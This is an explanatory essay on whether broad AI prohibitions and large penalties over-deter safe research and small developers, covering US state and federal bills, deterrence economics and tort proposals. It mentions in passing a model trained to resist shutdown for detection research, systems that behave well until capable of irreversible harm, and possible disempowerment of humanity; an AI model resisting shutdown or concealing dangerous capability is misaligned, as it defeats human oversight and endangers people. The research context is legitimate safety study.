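# Over-deterrence in AI regulation: how broad prohibitions and high penalties affect safe research and smaller developers

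## What over-deterrence is and which AI laws are accused of it

Over-deterrence, a term from the economic analysis of law, occurs when a legal threat stops activity whose benefits to society outweigh its harms. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) regulation make this objection to laws that forbid broad classes of system or attach very large penalties to duties with unclear limits. In a hypothetical case, a university group plans to further train an openly published language model to resist shutdown, then test ways of detecting and removing that behaviour. A new statute forbids anyone to develop a system that could easily become a "superintelligence". The university's lawyers think the project is probably lawful, but no court has interpreted the definition and the penalties include prison, so they refuse to approve the project and the group drops it.

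Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid lawful activity because they fear an authority may treat it as unlawful. It is also over-deterrence if the project would have produced useful detection methods at little risk, because society then lost by its end. But if the altered model could have escaped and done serious damage, the law was right to deter the project, even if it did so by accident. Nobody in the story weighed these benefits and risks. The opposite failure is under-deterrence, a legal threat too weak to stop activity that does society more harm than good. One statute can produce both failures if it scares off a careful university while a careless company treats the fine as a minor business expense.

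Economists usually start with the expected penalty, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Suppose a research group's lawyers put the chance of a successful prosecution at 1 per cent and the likely fine at $30 million. The expected penalty is then $300,000, which could exceed the group's grant. A vague law with moderate fines can therefore deter people as much as a clear law with enormous fines, if the vagueness raises the chance of punishment enough. This calculation works poorly for prison, since few researchers would accept even a small risk of it for a grant.

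The type of rule matters as well as the size of the penalty. A prohibition makes an activity unlawful however carefully it is done. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have proposed the plainest example in AI, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligent systems. A licensing rule permits an activity once an official has approved it, so the burden is the wait and the risk of refusal. The same bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

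A fine punishes the breach of a specific duty, whether or not anyone was harmed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies mostly on fines. A developer that failed to publish a required report, or to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, would face up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is closer to a prohibition aimed at a single company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the penalty for defying such an order at up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal charges for wilful defiance.

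Under liability for harm, a developer compensates people only after it has injured them. Strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful, while negligence makes it pay only if the harm came from its failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness falls between carelessness and intent, and requires that the developer consciously disregarded a serious risk. Legislators also use such standards for fines. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from knowingly making inaccurate statements in its transparency reports and excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake should not trigger that penalty.

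### The laws and bills

Much of the present argument goes back to California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them if a violation led to serious harm. Legislators softened it that August by replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against disaster with a duty of "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law, and by removing criminal penalties for false statements to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it in September, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

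Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report leaned towards disclosure and incident reporting. Wiener drew on it for a successor bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe the move away from liability as deliberate, and quote Wiener calling SB 1047 "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 "more focused on transparency". The maximum penalty also fell. SB 1047 would have covered only models costing at least $100 million in computing, which put its maximum for a first violation at $10 million or more, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million. New York also lowered its penalties. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on terms that cut those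 limits to $1 million and $3 million.

Another federal bill, S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* quotes the senator's office on how the Sanders–Casar bill would punish companies. The phrase "corporate death penalty" usually means forced dissolution.

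In the table, "operations" means the arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model, often abbreviated as FLOP.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties phase in over several years | Firms that supply or use AI systems in the EU; providers of general-purpose models | Article 99: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for forbidden practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Article 101: €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models. The higher figure normally applies |
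| California SB 1047 | Dead: governor's veto, September 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost, and of some costly modified versions | 10% of the model's computing cost; 30% for a repeat violation |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
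| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, chiefly those above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Pending; went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | At least $1 million a day, which is a minimum and not a cap, per Legisletter |
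| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending; went to House committees in July 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for those that also spend $1 billion or $10 billion on AI over three years and pass a revenue test | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order, with criminal penalties if wilful, per the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Pending in the House Homeland Security Committee | Operators of systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned them at least $500 million in the prior year | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, per Broadband Breakfast |
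| Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Pending in both houses since September 2026 | Anyone who develops or deploys superintelligence; developers of advanced AI during the pause | 20 years in prison for individuals; "corporate death penalty" for companies, per Stoll |

In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which concerns transparency in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill is similar to the California and New York laws.

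Every American measure in the table except the Sanders–Casar bill uses computing, revenue or spending thresholds to exclude most developers. A university group that trains its own models would almost certainly use fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A group that adapts someone else's very large model is less certain to be exempt under the FRONTIER Act, which counts computing from the original training run as well as from later modifications. The Sanders–Casar ban depends on what a system can do and, according to its official summary, applies to every "person or entity". It therefore has the widest reach of these measures, and it also carries the harshest punishment. The opening case is much easier to imagine under that bill than under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation and places most of its duties on companies with revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

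None of the federal bills is law, and little time remains to pass them. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to set the agenda but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes President Trump promising to become "Mr. Veto", and then "probably make deals".

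The Trump administration's record suggests that even modest bills would struggle to pass. In February 2026 the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah transparency bill that reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts, and the bill died in the state senate.

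Some members of Congress are trying to legislate before January. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act in the closing weeks of the session. House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill may be a draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June, not the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and her office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. Her November outline would override only the weaker state laws, so developers could face state duties on top of the federal ones.

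The new Congress will also include members who favour stronger penalties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Wiener, newly elected to the House, wants fines for breaking independently verified safety standards. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The law firm considers the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain under divided government, which seems right. For most of 2027, any penalties developers incur are likely to come from EU and state laws.

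### Three different complaints

People who say that such laws over-deter may mean that researchers will abandon safe and useful work, that small developers will lose ground to large ones, or that the public will miss out on benefits from AI. Any of these could be true without the others. A reporting duty, for example, might be expensive for a startup without stopping any research. Evidence for the first claim would be dropped projects; for the second, compliance costs relative to a firm's size; and for the third, an estimate of lost benefits against avoided harm.

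The complaint that AI laws harm research became prominent with SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would damage academic and public-sector work. Wiener replied that such groups fell outside its cost threshold. The dispute over the Sanders–Casar bill is different because some of the people who would have to stop work support it. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, not the company. They don't deny that the ban would end some research, but they think building superintelligence is too dangerous to continue.

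Venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, have argued on behalf of small developers, and Li made the same point about startups. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote its tiers with this objection in mind. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). His reply addresses direct legal duties, but not whether costs reach small firms indirectly, such as through the price of insurance or the terms on which large developers share their models.

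The broadest complaint is that over-deterrence harms the public, and Trump is its most powerful advocate. He wrote in September 2026 that the kind of regulation AI executives were requesting would, "if strongly implemented", drive their companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Newsom warned more mildly in his veto message that SB 1047 could curtail innovation that serves the public. Sanders answers that Trump cares mainly about the economic effects of a slowdown and understands little about the danger. Several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have themselves called for a slower pace.

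The FRONTIER Act would write a version of this comparison into law. It would create independent assessors to judge whether the largest developers have reduced risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The Sanders–Casar summary contains no such test for superintelligence, because its sponsors have already made that judgement for every system that meets the definition.

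## How unclear limits and large penalties produce excess caution

In the hypothetical case, the university's lawyers refused to approve a project they thought was probably lawful. Economists explain this kind of decision by treating a legal penalty as an uncertain cost and asking how much useful activity people will give up to make it less likely. The same reasoning explains why a large company might ignore the rule that stopped the university.

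### Probability and severity

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money elsewhere. Risk-neutral people, who care only about the average outcome, respond only to the expected penalty, so a rare large fine can deter them as much as a frequent small one. Because catching offenders is expensive and raising fines costs almost nothing, a government that wants cheap deterrence has an incentive to catch few people and punish them heavily. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with low odds of capture. An AI regulator would have a similar incentive, because writing a large fine into a statute costs much less than employing people who can inspect a training run.

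Few people are risk-neutral. In Becker's model, someone who dislikes risk responds more to an increase in the punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and someone who enjoys risk does the opposite. Becker read the evidence on serious crime as showing that offenders mostly enjoy risk. The people who run university laboratories or approve projects at companies probably don't, so a very large but rarely imposed penalty should deter them more than it deters typical offenders.

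Becker also subtracted the offender's gain from the harm when he calculated an offence's damage to society. George Stigler (1974) questioned this in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, asking what evidence there was that society places any value on the satisfaction someone gets from a murder or an arson. This objection is fair for those crimes but weak for AI research, where a project just over a legal line may still produce knowledge that other people want.

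Stigler argued that the need for marginal deterrence limits how severe punishments should be. Marginal deterrence is the extra discouragement a law provides against committing a worse offence instead of a lesser one. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000, so penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence. An AI statute that threatened the same sentence for running a forbidden experiment and for releasing a dangerous system would give someone who had already run the experiment little legal reason to stop there. If the statute set only a maximum sentence, judges could reduce this problem by saving the longest sentences for the worst conduct.

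He also thought enforcement agencies failed to take full account of the costs they imposed on the people they regulated. The US Federal Trade Commission could report that it had inspected 12,625 fur and textile plants in a year and settled 213 cases, but it had no criterion for judging whether that was a sensible amount of enforcement. An AI agency could publish similar statistics, but they would not include a project that a university's lawyers had turned down.

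### Two opposite effects of an uncertain limit

In these models, people generally know what the law forbids. Calfee and Craswell (1985) dropped that assumption in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper that preceded their 1986 article. They described conduct on a single scale, such as the risk that sparks from a railway will set fire to nearby fields. More risk saves the railway money but increases the farmers' losses. The ideal level is where a little more risk would add as much to the farmers' losses as to the railway's profits. If the law sets its limit there and everyone knows it, a profit-seeking railway stops exactly at the limit.

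Now suppose the railway learns the limit only after it has acted, when a court decides what was "reasonable". If it went too far, it must pay for all the harm. Calfee and Craswell found that this uncertainty creates two opposing incentives. The railway has less reason to take care because it may escape liability even if it is careless. But it also has an additional reason to take care, since each extra precaution makes a finding of liability less likely.

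An example with invented figures shows how uncertainty about liability can lead to either too much care or too little. An AI developer is already taking the ideal level of care, where one more precaution would cost $1 million and reduce the expected harm to others by $1 million. The developer has a 50 per cent chance of losing in court, so it expects to pay for only half of any harm. The precaution therefore saves it $500,000 in expected damages, which is less than the precaution costs. But the precaution also cuts its chance of losing to 49 per cent. If the total expected harm is $200 million, that reduction saves a further $2 million, so the developer buys the precaution and takes more care than it should. If the total expected harm is only $20 million, the reduction saves $200,000. The total saving is then $700,000, so the developer declines the precaution and has an incentive to take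 too little care.

Calfee and Craswell's general condition has the same structure. Let x* be the ideal level of risk, L the expected harm at a given level, and P the probability that a court finds that level unlawful. L′ and P′ are the rates at which those two quantities rise as risk increases. The developer's incentive at the ideal level then depends on the sign of

[1 − P(x*)] × L′(x*) − P′(x*) × L(x*).

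A positive result means too little caution and a negative result means too much.

Calfee and Craswell showed that court errors don't cancel out, even if they are equally likely in both directions. In a simple version of the model, where every accident does the same damage and the possible limits are spread evenly around the ideal, the result is usually too much caution, except when the ideal is to reduce the risk almost to zero. That exception matters for AI because people who want to ban superintelligence generally think that almost no chance of catastrophe is acceptable. If they are right, even this model gives some reason to expect too little caution from an uncertain rule.

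Excess caution arises because the penalty jumps at the legal limit. A developer barely over the limit pays for all the harm, while one barely under it pays nothing. If courts charged only for the extra harm beyond the limit, a tiny breach would cost almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell found that uncertainty could then cause too little caution but not too much. A fixed fine always creates a jump. Most of the AI penalties in current laws and bills are maximums, so a court could impose a small fine for a small breach, but a lawyer can't promise a client that it will.

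This also complicates the popular recommendation to divide the harm by the probability of punishment, so that an offender with a 1 in 10 chance of paying owes ten times the harm. Calfee and Craswell found that this multiplier is right when courts charge only for the extra harm. When courts charge for all the harm, the right multiplier is always smaller and can be below one, which means damages should be reduced. They also cite A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's point that the multiplier changes if a government can save money by catching fewer people. In *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), Craswell compared three ways of setting penalties and concluded that the usual formula generally fails under two of them. Multiplying a fine because prosecutions are rare can therefore be a mistake if people are already keeping well away from the limit.

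### A worked example

Fixed fines are the simplest case to calculate. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit for each unit of project scope, q, up to a maximum of 120. Scope could mean the number of experiments or how far they push a model's abilities. The legal limit is uncertain because a court's decision could vary. It averages 100 with a standard deviation of s, so about two-thirds of possible limits lie within s of 100. A developer over the limit pays a fixed penalty, F.

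The developer's expected result is its gain minus the expected penalty:

q − F × Φ(z), where z = (q − 100)/s.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below q, according to the bell-shaped normal distribution. The developer keeps expanding the project until one more unit of scope would raise the expected penalty by one unit. At that point,

φ(z) = s/F,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The curve normally has that height at two points, one on each side of the average, and the developer's best stopping place is the lower one. It must then compare that choice with ignoring the rule and going all the way to 120.

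With a penalty of 100, the developer stops at about 95 if the limit is fairly clear (s = 2) and at about 83 if it is unclear (s = 10). Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the stopping point to about 93.5 when the limit is clear, a loss of less than 2 units of activity, and to about 73 when it is unclear, a loss of more than 10. A legislator can therefore threaten a very large penalty without deterring much lawful work if people know where the limit is. If they don't, the same increase stops a lot of work that a court would probably have allowed.

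A small penalty has the opposite effect. With F = 20 and s = 10, the required height of the bell curve is 0.5, but a normal curve never rises above about 0.4. No stopping place satisfies the equation, so the developer goes to 120. With s = 10 the developer ignores any penalty below about 37, while with s = 2 it starts to comply at about 25. Vagueness thus weakens small penalties and makes large ones stop more lawful work. When s = 10, no fine persuades this developer to stop at exactly 100; it either stops at about 91 or below, or ignores the limit completely.

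This caution would be hard to detect from prosecution records. With F = 1,000 and s = 10, the developer stops 27 units below the average limit, where its activity has only a 0.3 per cent chance of being unlawful. A government could enforce such a law for years without a conviction, and the lack of convictions would not show that the law had done no harm.

Uncertainty also harms the developer directly. With a penalty of 100, its expected result falls from about 94 when s = 2 to about 79 when s = 10. It would even prefer a fairly clear limit averaging 85 to an unclear one averaging 100. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, uses a similar argument to explain why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if those rules are clear. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's 2017 summary of the paper, greater uncertainty harms firms when an agency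 is more likely to pursue large violations than small ones. This is some reason to trust companies that ask for clarity, since they would benefit from it even if the clear rule were stricter.

A legislature that can't write a clear limit could set a higher one. In the example, with a penalty of 100 and s = 10, an average limit of about 117 would lead the developer to stop at 100. Calfee and Craswell recommend this kind of correction in principle, but warn that nobody knows much about how rewording a standard affects the range of court decisions. A higher limit is also risky if developers differ, because one high enough to reassure cautious developers may allow reckless ones to do real damage.

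Because the figures are invented, they show the direction of the effect but not its size under any actual law. The example uses a bell curve, which gives little probability to extreme court decisions, so a lawyer who fears a bizarre interpretation would recommend a wider margin than the example implies. It also assumes that each unit of scope is equally valuable. In a real project, the last few experiments may add little, in which case giving them up would lose less than the example implies.

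People may also become less cautious with time. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article about how lawyers advise clients on uncertain rules, argues that the market for legal advice tends to gradually reduce compliance. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains unclear. The article also argues that people tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is reduced, so regulators as well as companies have a reason to want clearer rules. The excess caution in the example is probably greatest soon after a law takes effect, when no court has interpreted it and few lawyers know what the authorities will tolerate.

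### Why one fine can stop a researcher and not a company

The developer in the example keeps all the benefits of its work, but a university researcher usually keeps only some of them. If a project finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models, most of the benefit goes to companies that use the method and to the public, while the researcher gets a publication and perhaps a better job.

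If the researcher keeps one-tenth of the benefit, the effect on the decision is the same as multiplying the penalty by ten, because the researcher weighs 0.1 units of gain against the full penalty. The table shows the scope each person would choose.

| Penalty (F) | Clear limit (s = 2), keeps all the benefit | Clear limit, keeps a tenth | Unclear limit (s = 10), keeps all the benefit | Unclear limit, keeps a tenth |
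|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 94.6 | 120 | 79.6 |
| 100 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 83.4 | 72.8 |
| 1,000 | 93.5 | 92.2 | 72.8 | 65.4 |

With an unclear limit and a penalty of 20, a company that keeps the whole benefit goes 20 units past the average limit, while a researcher who keeps a tenth stops 20 units short of it. The law fails to stop activity lawmakers probably meant to prevent and discourages activity they probably meant to allow. Raising the penalty to 100 keeps the company within the average limit but makes the researcher stop 7 units earlier. A clearer limit would help the researcher much more than a lower penalty.

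Real projects are often all or nothing, which makes the contrast starker. A project with a fixed scope of 90, an unclear limit and a penalty of 100 has a 16 per cent chance of being unlawful, so the expected penalty is about 16. The company proceeds because it would gain 90, but the researcher would gain only 9 and drops the project, although its total value to society is still 90. The university group described at the start is in roughly the researcher's position. With the clear limit, the chance of illegality would be negligible and both would proceed.

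The same fine is a heavier burden on a researcher than on a large company. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but most researchers couldn't pay it. This effect has a limit, because a larger fine can't take more from someone who has already lost everything. Prison can still punish a person who has no money left. Becker measured the cost of prison to an offender as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom and consumption, so a sentence of a given length generally costs more to people who could earn more outside, such as skilled AI researchers. A company may be able to pay an employee's legal bills, but it can't serve a prison sentence on the employee's behalf.

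Prison also costs society more than a fine. A fine transfers money from the offender to other people, and little is lost apart from the cost of collecting it. Imprisonment, as Becker noted, harms the offender and makes everyone else pay for guards and buildings. A legislature might still choose prison for people who can't pay a large enough fine, or for executives who would treat a fine as the company's problem.

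Risk aversion strengthens the incentive towards excess caution, as Calfee and Craswell showed for the case in which defendants must pay for all the harm. Employees have more reason to be risk-averse than shareholders, who can spread their money over many firms, because an employee has only one career. A lawyer who approves a project that later leads to a prosecution may lose their job, but seldom faces consequences for blocking a useful one. Lawyers also often get almost none of a project's benefit, so if they have the final say, its value to everybody else may hardly affect the decision.

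### When caution is worth its cost

People who favour strict rules can accept this arithmetic but object that the example assumes its conclusion, because it treats all work below 100 as safe and considers only how much of it the law will discourage. Suppose instead that nobody knows where the danger begins. The best estimate is 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and going past the true danger point would do 1,000 units of harm. Society then faces the same gamble that the developer faced with a penalty of 1,000, so the best scope for society is about 73 and the developer's wide safety margin is correct.

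In this version, over-deterrence arises only if the law is less clear than the danger itself, the penalty exceeds the harm, or the person deciding keeps too little of the benefit. The first condition is hard to assess for superintelligence, because a legal definition can be vague both from poor drafting, which lawmakers could fix, and from ignorance about which systems would be dangerous, which better drafting can't remove.

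Their other main reply concerns harms too large for anyone to pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people who are "judgment proof", meaning that they can't pay in full what a court says they owe, and noted that firms can be judgment proof too. Under strict liability, such a firm tends to take too little care because it can lose only what it owns, however much damage it does. Firms can make this worse by placing a risky activity in a subsidiary with few assets.

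A company worth $50 billion, for instance, might run a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would save society $50 billion on average and save the company $250 million. A company that considered only its own losses wouldn't buy the safeguard, and its decision would be the same if the potential damage doubled to $20 trillion. In the earlier example, a developer with 20 units to lose goes to 120 even if the harm beyond the limit would be a million units.

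*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes a technical exception in which a judgment-proof party may take too much care. This can happen when precautions reduce the chance of an accident, but never when they reduce only its size. One reason is that a firm expecting to go bankrupt after an accident pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise receive. This discount is only as large as the chance of the accident. If that chance is 1 per cent, the $1 billion safeguard costs the company about $10 million less, which is far too little to justify buying it.

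For the most extreme harms, the problem is worse than bankruptcy, because there might be no court left to award damages. Any penalty meant to prevent such a disaster has to apply before it happens. That favours licensing, inspection and fines for breaking safety duties, but uncertain limits cause the most trouble under these types of rule. Liability for harm avoids some of that trouble but applies too late. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make it apply earlier.

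### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes for which compensation wouldn't be feasible. Tort law, under which people sue for injuries, therefore gives developers too little reason to be careful. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two faults in current American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which punish the defendant with payments beyond the victim's loss.

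Weil's remedy for the negligence requirement is strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. Calfee and Craswell's analysis implies that this would remove a cause of excess caution. A developer that must always pay for the harm it causes doesn't have to guess what a court will consider reasonable. It no longer faces a sudden jump in liability for falling just short of that standard, so it has no incentive to keep far away from an uncertain line. A solvent developer worried about vague standards could therefore find strict liability easier to plan around than negligence, even though it may sound harsher.

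Liability gives a company no further financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. In Weil's example in Noema, a system that kills a million people would bankrupt the company, so further deaths would make no difference to its finances. He proposes that courts add punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where an AI system causes harm that the company can afford to pay for and the incident is related to a risk of something far worse. This would "pull forward" the liability that a court could never collect after the catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the damages should be calculated so that developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

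A hypothetical system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in uncollectable damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident through the same weakness. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive payment is $100 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to spend up to that amount on removing the weakness before either accident happens.

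The scheme depends on the smaller accidents being reasonably common. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the same calculation would require $100 billion in punitive damages, and the $50 billion company would be judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges this problem in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, where he writes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks when "warning shots" are unlikely. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible damage would give courts no near misses to consider. Another gap he mentions is that a leading laboratory's progress may push rivals to move faster and take less care. He doesn't think courts could or should hold the laboratory liable for what those rivals do.

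Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training a model to avoid the specific failures that have led to lawsuits while leaving the underlying weakness in place. Weil accepts that this is a potential Goodhart problem, in which a measure stops working once people have a reason to manipulate it. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and would give heavy weight to how closely the two are linked. This condition is sensible, but it would require a court to decide a research question on which specialists may disagree. Calfee and Craswell's model contains the same incentive, since a defendant gains from anything that makes it less likely to pay damages, although in their railway example only real safety does that.

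The amount of damages would be uncertain too. If expert estimates of the catastrophe's probability in the numerical case ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the punitive award could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. A large risk-neutral company that could pay the highest award might not change its behaviour much if courts were equally likely to err in either direction. A smaller or more cautious developer would have good reason to worry, and might abandon a useful product because one plaintiff's expert witness could give a high estimate. The proposal could therefore cause over-deterrence, even though it is meant to make developers pay no more than the expected harm.

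Legal scholars also disagree about how central liability should be. Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in response to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or his plan's political prospects. That understates the difficulty, because rare warning shots and possible manipulation are problems even for someone who shares his view of the risk.

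Insurance is meant to cover damages that developers couldn't pay themselves. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that requiring insurance would make many systems safer. They expect insurers, lacking good data on AI accidents and on which precautions work, to help customers limit their legal exposure through lawyers and symbolic safeguards. If insurers are also reluctant to sell large policies against catastrophe, some companies may ignore the risk, however much they would legally owe.

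## Defining the AI that a law forbids

People leave a wider margin around a legal limit when it can plausibly be read in more ways. When a law forbids a kind of AI, most of this ambiguity comes from the definition. Legislators can define the forbidden system by outcome (it causes a catastrophe, or could), by capability (it exceeds humans in most domains) or by a named trait, such as the ability to hack into computers. The Sanders–Casar bill combines all three, so readers can compare the advice a cautious lawyer would give about each.

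### Outcomes

The clearest outcome rule would forbid any system that has already caused a specified harm. A lawyer could approve almost any project under it, because nothing is unlawful until the harm has happened. For the same reason, the rule is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to enforce the law. Legislators therefore tend to write "could cause" or similar wording, which makes a system's legality depend on a prediction. Half of the bill's definition of superintelligence relies on such a prediction. According to the Los Angeles Times, that half covers systems capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

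There is a good case for defining a ban this way, because it targets what people fear and leaves out systems that are merely clever. A program that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could do nothing else would stay lawful. The definition also wouldn't go out of date when developers changed their methods, as a rule about a particular training technique would.

There is no accepted test for whether an AI model could disempower humanity. Suppose one expert puts the chance for a planned model at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. A court can't determine from the word "could" which figure is too high, or whether to judge the model alone in a sealed laboratory or with internet access, money and human accomplices. A company that wants to proceed can usually find an expert who will give the lower figure.

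Under an outcome definition, a cautious lawyer would probably advise against only a few kinds of project, mainly the largest general-purpose training runs and agents with broad control over computer networks. Most academic work would go ahead, because the small models that universities train can't plausibly overthrow a government. An outcome definition is therefore unlikely to over-deter small developers, though it may not do enough to deter large developers that are confident their systems are safe.

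### Capabilities

The other half of the definition compares AI with people, and the sponsors' description of it changed within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

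The later wording is narrower. It requires "most" domains, which would be at least 51 out of a hundred, whereas 20 might count as a broad range. A model that only equals people no longer qualifies. The sponsors also removed the phrase about easy modification. This matters to anyone who works with openly published models, because the owner of a fairly weak model can't know what abilities a stranger might unlock with cheap additional training. In their reference to the US government, the sponsors dropped "undermining" and kept "overthrowing". A propaganda system might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it. However, both documents are descriptions for the public, and a court would apply the wording that Congress enacted.

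Neither description specifies which humans the AI has to outperform. On a list of 100 cognitive domains, a model might outperform the average adult in 80, a trained professional in 40 and the world's best specialist in 10. It would exceed humans "across most domains" when compared with the average adult, but not when compared with professionals. In this example, the choice of comparison matters more than the change from "a broad range" to "most". The count also depends on how the list divides subjects into domains. Counting mathematics as ten domains and medicine as one would give a different result from doing the reverse.

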